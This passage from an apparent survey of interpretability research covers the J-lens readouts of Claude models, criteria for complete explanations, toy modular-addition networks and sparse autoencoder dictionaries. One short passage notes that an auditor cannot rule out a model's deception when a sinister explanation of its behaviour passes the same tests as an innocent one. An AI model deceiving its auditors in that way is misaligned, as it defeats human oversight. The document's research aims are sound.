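The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, such as "spider".

The averaging removes most effects that are specific to one context. For example, in a prompt about legs, slightly strengthening the "spider" direction might mainly raise the score of "8". Across a thousand unrelated texts, such effects largely cancel out, and the tendency to say "spider" remains.

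The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers, which assumes that they use the same directions as the last layer. It works reasonably well in late layers and poorly in earlier ones. The tuned lens trains a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction, and it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one prompt, the J-lens readout went from "color" through "Mars" to "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, the difference arises because a trained map picks up everything that usually follows from a concept, whereas the tiny change used by the J-lens is too small to set off that further processing.

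### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can add up to any activation. The J-space includes only activations that are sums of at most about 25 J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. The researchers split an activation into its J-space component, which is the nearest such sum, and a remainder.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, about 25 J-lens vectors were active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. They never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions did. Readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and gave the next token in the last few. The intermediate results appeared from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

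The paper compares this part of the model to the global workspace, a concept from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most brain processing is unconscious and specialised, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many processes can access. The team tested whether the J-space has five properties of such a channel, and took no position on whether the model experiences anything.

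### Five properties

Reporting came first. The team told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the answer did. They then exchanged the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". J-lens vectors should affect what a model says, since that is how the method finds them, so the team also built vectors for concepts without the lens and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance, yet it was far more effective in a swap. A similar test used questions with an unstated intermediate step:

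| What the team swapped | New item among the model's top five reports | New answer ranked first in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

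The model can also partly control what is in the J-space. The team told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although the output contained only the copied sentence. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

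The tests of reasoning resemble those on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but use the lens instead of a graph. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top result in the lens was 21, then 42, then 49 as the layers progressed. The lens also showed planned rhymes. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of a line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme.

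A simpler explanation for some of these results, discussed in the commissioned review, is that the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a general "capital city" direction, so swapping France directly swaps part of the answer. If so, swapping France should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer itself, but in Sonnet 4.5 it took effect about 17% earlier. In the reviewer's own tests with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the simpler explanation may still account for part of the effect there.

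The evidence that many different computations can use the same J-space content is weaker. In the best example, the same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words poorly match the ones it uses.

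The fifth property is that routine processing bypasses the workspace. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in all three tasks, so a word in the readout may have no effect on what the model is currently doing.

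The line-break task gave a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to wrap text, no character counts appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the team asked how long a line was, counts did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently uses the count in both tasks, but makes it available in words only when asked for it.

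In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across many layers. Performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and the model's summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. On maths problems, performance fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

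### How close is the comparison with the brain?

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark and list close parallels with the theory, including small capacity and wide broadcasting. MLP layers in the middle of Sonnet 4.5 amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

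Their commentary grew out of an exchange with Anthropic's team, and some of their objections led to new experiments. For example, information enters the brain's workspace abruptly, but an early draft of the paper had not shown this happening in the model. To test for this, the team blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the depth onwards it was close to the activation for one country or the other.

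Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. In a follow-up test, the model read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six appeared in the lens at a time, with one or two in any single layer. When they were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the lens after the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. Twenty-five active vectors may therefore amount to one or two ideas that overlap with many words.

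The brain keeps information active through loops, while a transformer passes through its layers once per token and can loop only by writing text and reading it back. The theory also predicts neurons dedicated to the workspace, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model computes, so nobody could isolate it by listing neurons.

### Better lenses, and a model where the lens failed

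The J-lens has had two revisions. *R-lens* leaves the model's computation unchanged but alters how errors propagate through the backward pass that computes the derivatives. This gives clearer readouts in early layers. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so the J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens change and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate results more reliably than either earlier lens, but they present the work as preliminary.

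The method doesn't seem to work on every model. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed replication on GPT-2 in which the older logit lens ranked the correct answer higher at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019 and may not have much of a workspace. The Anthropic team had not studied how the J-space depends on model size. The review's author and two colleagues reproduced many of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts.

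### What remains unexplained

The J-lens can show that Sonnet 4.5 has reached "spider", but not how it got there from "spins webs". As the review notes, the lens finds variables, not algorithms. One possible partial exception is in Qwen, where Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, and suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The lens may therefore sometimes show which operation a model is about to perform, though the reviewer calls this result preliminary.

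Attribution graphs show some of the steps, but they hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas". Each graph also covers only one output token, while current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

More than 90% of the variance in the activations lies outside the J-space, as does most of what the model needs to write fluent text. Researchers can explain one such skill, line breaking, in detail, but doing so took a long paper. Even within the J-space, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Many concepts have no single-token name, and some readouts make no sense to anyone. The workspace paper doesn't identify the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space, or yet provide a way to predict which tasks will need it.

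## What would count as a full representation?

Researchers can explain parts of a model without explaining the rest, so a claim to have explained a whole model needs tests that it could fail. Researchers have not agreed on a list, but five conditions come up repeatedly. A full representation should match the model's internal steps (faithfulness) and leave out nothing that matters for its performance (completeness). It should be much shorter than the weights (brevity), let a reader predict what the model will do (readability), and hold for inputs not used to build it (validity on new inputs). Nobody has met all five conditions for a useful language model. The closest cases are tiny networks that do a single task.

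### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, its answer for 100 + 50 is 37. The network has about 227,000 weights and 512 neurons. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, and the team trained the network on 30% of them.

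People do this kind of sum on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network does something similar:

1. The embedding turns the number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the two points into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the point reached by rotating through both angles.
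3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With a single circle, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on others.

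### Faithfulness

The description "add the numbers and take the remainder" predicts this network's answers, but it would fit any network that gets the sums right, whatever happens inside. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls such a description behaviourally faithful. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match the model's own, which researchers usually check by intervening on the model's internals.

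The most common intervention is ablation. If the account with circles is right, the network should need only its five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed each frequency separately from the output scores, and the loss rose significantly each time. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding a little noise. They also replaced 433 of the neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised an already tiny loss by 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

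Researchers use causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and coauthors introduced in 2022, to test a hypothesis about what a part of the model depends on. They replace the part's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a direction in the MLP represents cos(w(a+b)), its value for 20 + 30 should work just as well for 10 + 40. If the model's answer changes, the direction must depend on something else too.

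Both tests usually report averages over many inputs, which can hide rare failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a worst-case ablation, which assumes that the unexplained parts take whichever values would lower the model's performance most. The explanation can guarantee the performance that remains.

### Completeness

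An explanation can pass these tests and still cover only a small part of a model. Researchers measure how much is missing by running the readable substitute in place of the original and comparing losses. They often report the result as "loss recovered", which measures how much better the substitute is than deleting the part it replaces.

An invented example shows why this score misleads. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00. Its loss is 12 when one layer's activations are set to zero, and 2.05 when a readable substitute supplies them. Then

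loss recovered = (12 − 2.05) / (12 − 2.00) = 99.5%

The score looks nearly perfect mainly because the comparison is easy. A loss of 12 is about what Kimi K3 would get if it treated all 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a more demanding measure, which this report calls "compute recovered". It is the share of the model's training compute that would be enough to train an ordinary model as good as the substitute. Suppose that loss falls with training compute C as

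loss = 1.70 + A · C^(−0.05)

where A is a constant and 1.70 is a floor that no amount of training can get below. Only the part above the floor depends on compute, and it is 0.30 for the model and 0.35 for the substitute. So

compute recovered = (0.30 / 0.35)^(1/0.05) = 0.857²⁰ ≈ 0.046

The substitute with the 99.5% score performs only as well as a model trained with about 5% of the compute. The two measures can differ as widely for real substitutes. One that Gao and colleagues built for a single layer of GPT-4 scored 98.2% on the older measure and 10% on the new one.

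Compute recovered depends heavily on the loss curve, which is hard to estimate. If the floor in the example were 1.50, the same substitute would score 15%. An average loss also doesn't show which abilities are missing, so *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, recommends talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse. The posts also note that using the network's own units as the "explanation" is an easy way to get a perfect score.

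Even a substitute that performs perfectly can contain a part that nobody understands. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2023 account of addition described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. They explained this step for a related network, which adds modulo 59 using the "pizza" algorithm. The algorithm averages the two points on the circle, giving a midpoint whose angle the MLP then has to double. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose value is ⅔ · cos(k(a+b−c)), in units where a full turn is 2π. The team calculated a limit on the approximation error directly from the weights, without running the network on every input.

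### Brevity

A model's weights describe it faithfully and completely, but reading them doesn't help us understand it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about theories of how networks learn, and compares a theory that describes everything to a map the size of the world.

The minimum description length principle measures brevity in bits. The cost of an explanation is

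L(explanation) + L(corrections)

where the first term is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down and the second is the number needed to correct its mistakes. Leaving out a detail makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so it is worthwhile only if the detail takes more bits to state than to correct.

At 32 bits each, the adding network's weights take up about seven million bits. A table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits. The rule "add and take the remainder" would take at most a few hundred, but it describes only the outputs. The account with circles is longer than the rule because it also explains how the network computes them. It therefore makes sense to compare the lengths of explanations only when they are about equally faithful. For a large language model, the memorised facts alone would make any faithful description long.

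### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Gross and colleagues tested the brevity and faithfulness of explanations together by turning the explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

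A proof in this study is a calculation on a network's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 17 million possible inputs. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
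| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with the size of the number | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Understanding the network made the proof millions of times shorter, but the guarantee became weaker because the network follows the simple description only approximately. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the description more closely. The length of a proof therefore indicates how simple the explanation is, and the strength of its guarantee indicates how faithful the explanation is to the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for good explanations in interpretability, endorses compact proofs as a test of both.

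Compact proofs can also expose gaps in explanations that seemed finished. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that learn operations similar to addition on a circle. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks but had missed much of their structure. The paper's fuller explanation gave good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks where the proof failed turned out to work differently.

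The main obstacle is that every simplification leaves a small error, and a proof has to allow for those errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If so, compact proofs may be unachievable for deep networks even when the explanation of the network is good.

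### Readability

Researchers can test readability by having a person or another language model read the description and predict what the described model will do. These predictions should be better than predictions made without the description, because one language model can often guess what another will write.

The same kind of test works for labels of single features, but it can be too lenient. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave the label "stop" a high score because it covers every case where the feature is active (high recall), even though it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive (low precision). A fair test has to measure both, and Gao and colleagues found that measuring precision takes a great deal of compute when a large model makes the predictions.

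A readable account of a mechanism should also lead to predictions that aren't obvious from the task, as the account of the pizza algorithm does. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, their average is close to the centre and has hardly any direction, so that circle is little help in adding them. Yip and colleagues found that the network uses additional frequencies to compensate in these cases.

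### Validity on new inputs

Early in training, the adding network memorises its training questions, so it answers all of them correctly but gets most others wrong. It switches to the method with circles much later. Before the switch, someone who checked "it adds modulo 113" against the training questions alone would have accepted an explanation that was wrong for most inputs.

When a model has only 12,769 possible questions, researchers can check the explanation on all of them. K3 has about 10⁵² possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to check. For a model like that, researchers have to test the explanation on different kinds of input from those they used to build it, and search for inputs where its predictions differ from the model's outputs. A proof could cover every input, but only if someone finds one short enough to check. Faithfulness is always relative to a set of inputs, as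 Gauderis and colleagues emphasise, so anyone who claims to have explained a model should state which inputs the explanation covers.

### Why there is no shared definition

As recently as 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box* proposed a new definition of mechanistic interpretability: studying networks' inner computations and translating them into "human-understandable algorithms". Few researchers would object to this definition, but it leaves open how closely the algorithm has to match the network, how much of the network it has to cover, and which humans have to understand it.

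These questions are hard to settle because the conditions conflict. In the compact proofs, shorter arguments usually gave weaker guarantees, and the best combination depends on the purpose rather than on the network. A rough account of one circuit may be enough to fix a bug, but not to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour. Readability also depends on the reader, since only some people can follow a page of trigonometry.

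Gauderis and colleagues try to make the trade-off explicit with a framework they call compositional interpretability. It treats a model as a wiring diagram plus a description of what each part computes. An explanation is faithful if someone could use it to rebuild every part to within a chosen tolerance. Among faithful explanations, the best is the shortest, with length measured as

bits for the wiring + bits for the parts + bits for relating the parts to human concepts

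Their example is a small classifier that receives 64 numbers and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram. Drawn as a single block, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version in which the animal and colour outputs share an intermediate step takes 1,824 bits, and removing the connection from that step to the colour output reduces this to 1,744. The shortest version is also the easiest to read, because each output has its own path.

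The weak point is the last term, the difficulty of relating the parts to human concepts. Rewriting a model can save bits while making each part harder to understand, and under the framework this is an improvement only if the saving is larger than the added difficulty. Nobody knows how to measure that difficulty objectively. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people are likely to find readable, such as sparse ones, but someone still has to decide which structures count as readable. Small errors in the parts could also build up, as they did in the compact proofs. So far, the proposal offers a common way to compare explanations, with numbers worked out only for this small example.

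### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Because the network was so small, they could search it exhaustively for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

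This is possible because anyone interpreting the network has to choose which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if the dividing line is at 0.25, and "A and B" if it is at 0.75. Later neurons require similar choices, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

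The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 places that passed the intervention tests perfectly, including some for both algorithms. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

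The problem may be less severe in real models than in these toy networks. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations each, at least up to four gates, and language models learn a great many tasks. Many of the competing circuits also leave out parts of the network, which a full representation could not do. However, Gauderis and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and coauthors that this kind of matching can fit any algorithm to any network unless researchers restrict how the network may represent things, for example to linear directions.

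Explanations that seem to conflict can also turn out to be compatible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) showed that the pizza algorithm and the one from 2023, which researchers call the "clock", are versions of one more abstract method, though researchers had treated them as different ways to add. Each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits all the groups. In the same way, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. The two accounts still differ on how the neurons narrow down the answers, so whether they count as one explanation or two depends on how much detail the reader needs.

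Some uses don't require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. A monitor that reliably catches dangerous requests is useful even if another explanation of its signal fits equally well, and people can judge an edit to the model by its effects.

Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem when people need to know the model's actual reasons. If one explanation for a refused loan is the applicant's income and an equally good one is their postcode, the applicant can't tell which to challenge. An auditor who finds an innocent explanation for a model's behaviour can't rule out deception if a sinister explanation passes the same tests. Scientists who hope to learn a new method from a model could study one that it doesn't use. Explanations that agree on every tested input may also predict different behaviour on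 new ones, so it is risky to rely on any one of them in unfamiliar situations.

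## How far do learned feature dictionaries get?

If a model overlaps many features in the same dimensions, researchers have to find the direction it uses for each feature before they can read it. From 2024 to early 2025, much of the field tried to do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers have used SAEs to find a wide range of recognisable concepts in commercial models. But the dictionaries leave out so much that a model performs far worse when it runs on the reconstructed activations, and simpler methods are usually better at detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance. SAEs look more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

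### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. For each dictionary entry i, the encoder computes how strongly the activation x matches that entry. The decoder then adds up the matching entries' directions d_i to approximate x:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The training objective doesn't specify which concepts to find. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it. Researchers usually call the entries features, although an entry may not correspond to anything the model being studied uses.

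Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and its value at a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge was (3, 4). The dictionary has three entries: "San Francisco" with direction (1, 0), "bridge" with direction (0, 1), and "Golden Gate Bridge" with direction (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1, the SAE could describe the activation in several ways:

| Active entries | x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
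|---|---|---|---|---|
| "San Francisco" at 3, "bridge" at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The specific entry has a lower loss than the two general ones, although both descriptions are exact. The last row shows a side effect called shrinkage, where the loss is lowest when the SAE sets the entry's activation below its true value. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations, a method called TopK.

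### Imitating a computation

An SAE describes a state of the model but not how the model got there. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its entries can replace the layer's neurons. If entry s in one layer writes the direction d_s, and entry t in a later layer has input weights w_t, then w_t · d_s gives the strength of the direct connection between them, which is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders this way in 2024 to trace circuits through small models.

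Models often build up one feature over several neighbouring layers, and separate transcoders would list every stage as a new entry. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is then

ŷ_ℓ = Σ f_k,i · d_k→ℓ,i, summed over all entries i in layers k ≤ ℓ

The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a cross-layer transcoder in place of the model's MLPs, with its errors corrected for each prompt. The transcoder is a much weaker substitute without this correction. In the accompanying methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and coauthors replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model. The resulting model kept the original attention layers but chose the same most likely next token as the original on only about half the prompts. The transcoder's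 direct connections to later layers can also skip steps that the model really takes, so a shorter circuit isn't necessarily more faithful.

### What 34 million features covered

The best-known dictionaries come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the active entries together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

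Many entries represented more than particular words. One was active on a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and an invalid function argument, but not on typos in English prose. When the team made it strongly active on correct code, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they made it strongly negative on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. For 82% of a sample of entries from the smallest SAE, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry, so the SAE wasn't just rediscovering the model's neurons.

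The team reported that the set was incomplete. About 65% of the entries in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million test tokens, which left about 12 million live entries. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

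A concept without its own entry may still be represented by a combination of entries, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in that one layer. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did.

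A month later, Gao and colleagues described their GPT-4 SAE, the one that recovered 10% of training compute. It has 16 million entries and was trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from one layer. Only 7% of its entries were dead, because of better initialization and an extra loss term that trained dead entries to reduce the remaining reconstruction error. But many entries were hard to interpret, as a large share of their randomly sampled activations didn't fit a single meaning. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

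In a harder test on GPT-2, the same team replaced the entries' activations with predictions from simple explanations written as short token patterns. The resulting model did better than one that predicts each token only from the token before it, but was still far from GPT-2. A good reconstruction is of limited use to a reader if the written explanations can't reproduce it.

### Larger models since then

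Later projects have covered bigger models and more layers, but apparently none has trained a bigger dictionary for a single layer. The interpretability company Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs at that scale. Goodfire then worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight predecessor of K3. *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes how engineers steered the model in the middle of its reasoning and collected 3 billion activations from it overnight. That is less than a tenth of what Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4.

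The most thorough recent release is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It includes SAEs for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion weights. The widest SAEs have about 131,000 entries per layer, or about 5.2 million across the 40 layers of the largest model.

None of these projects seems to have reported recovering more than 10% of compute on a comparable model. Bushnaq knew of no score higher than GPT-4's at the time of posting, and guessed that most SAEs recover between 1% and 10%, or less. These figures are for replacing a single layer. Studying a whole circuit requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may make the model even worse.

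### The unexplained remainder

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". Gurnee (2024) found that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. The missing part therefore contains information that the model uses, rather than just random noise.

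Enlarging the dictionary helps only to some extent. Gao and colleagues could fit their results well only by assuming that some error would remain at any dictionary size. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A linear map from the original activation predicted about half of the error. The rest may have a structure that a sum of a few directions can't express.

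Explaining a lot of variance doesn't show that the dictionary is right, either. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports a weekend experiment that grouped activations into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. Clustering doesn't assume that activations are sums of separate features, so an SAE's high score is weak evidence that they are.

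### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, its entries often split into more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" entry in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries may just be more detailed, but the number of entries depends on the size someone chose for the dictionary, so we can't use it to count the model's features.

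Absorption is a more serious problem because it makes entries unreliable. In the Golden Gate example, the loss was lower when the specific entry included the San Francisco direction and the "San Francisco" entry stayed inactive. Someone who relied on that entry to find texts about the city would miss those about the bridge. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found absorption in real SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 when it tested whether they had entries for a word's first letter. One entry seemed to detect words that start with "s", but it was inactive on "short". An entry for "short" had absorbed the "starts with s" direction, which the model used to spell the word. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAEs didn't solve the problem.

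*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* proposes nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Training requires the first entries to reconstruct the activations both alone and with the rest, so they have to stay general. Google DeepMind adopted a version for Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. Nesting reduces absorption, but researchers still have to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries.

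### Two runs, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. With 131,000 features per SAE, only about 30% were shared across runs.

A hopeful explanation is that the model has far more features than any dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) develops a version of this view, comparing an SAE to someone describing daily life with a limited vocabulary. With very few words, a word such as "sidewalktree" might be useful, but with more words it makes sense to keep "sidewalk" and "tree" separate. The paper proves that under certain conditions, dictionaries approximately recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. If those conditions hold, some features should appear in every dictionary above a certain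 size, and large dictionaries should contain both general features and their more specific versions.

Other evidence suggests that some entries are not basic units. Leask and coauthors (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and could break entries into smaller parts. The entry for "Einstein", for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Both views could be partly right if common features are stable and the choice of rarer ones is somewhat arbitrary. Either way, a finding that depends on one entry in one dictionary needs checking in another dictionary.

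### Curved features

SAEs assume that each feature is a single direction, but a model represents some variables as curves. One example is the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described earlier. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and coauthors (2024) found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found candidates by looking for groups of SAE entries with similar directions. When they changed a point's position on the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "two days from Monday" changed accordingly.

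An SAE can approximate a circle by placing many entries around it. With seven evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, a point midway between two of them loses 19% of its squared length. With 100 directions, it loses 0.1%. Training can therefore always reduce the error a little by adding more entries to a commonly occurring curve, and it may do this instead of finding rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) showed with a mathematical model that, under some conditions, a dictionary would contain far fewer distinct features than entries as a result. It is unclear whether real SAEs meet those conditions.

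### The comparisons of 2025

A dictionary with all these faults could still be useful. In early 2025, three groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods, such as linear probes. A linear probe is a single direction fitted to labelled examples of one concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and coauthors trained classifiers on 113 datasets. They included the conditions where a dictionary of concepts should help most: few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers built on SAE features did best on some datasets. But when the best method for each dataset was chosen by validation score, including SAEs among the options brought no consistent improvement.

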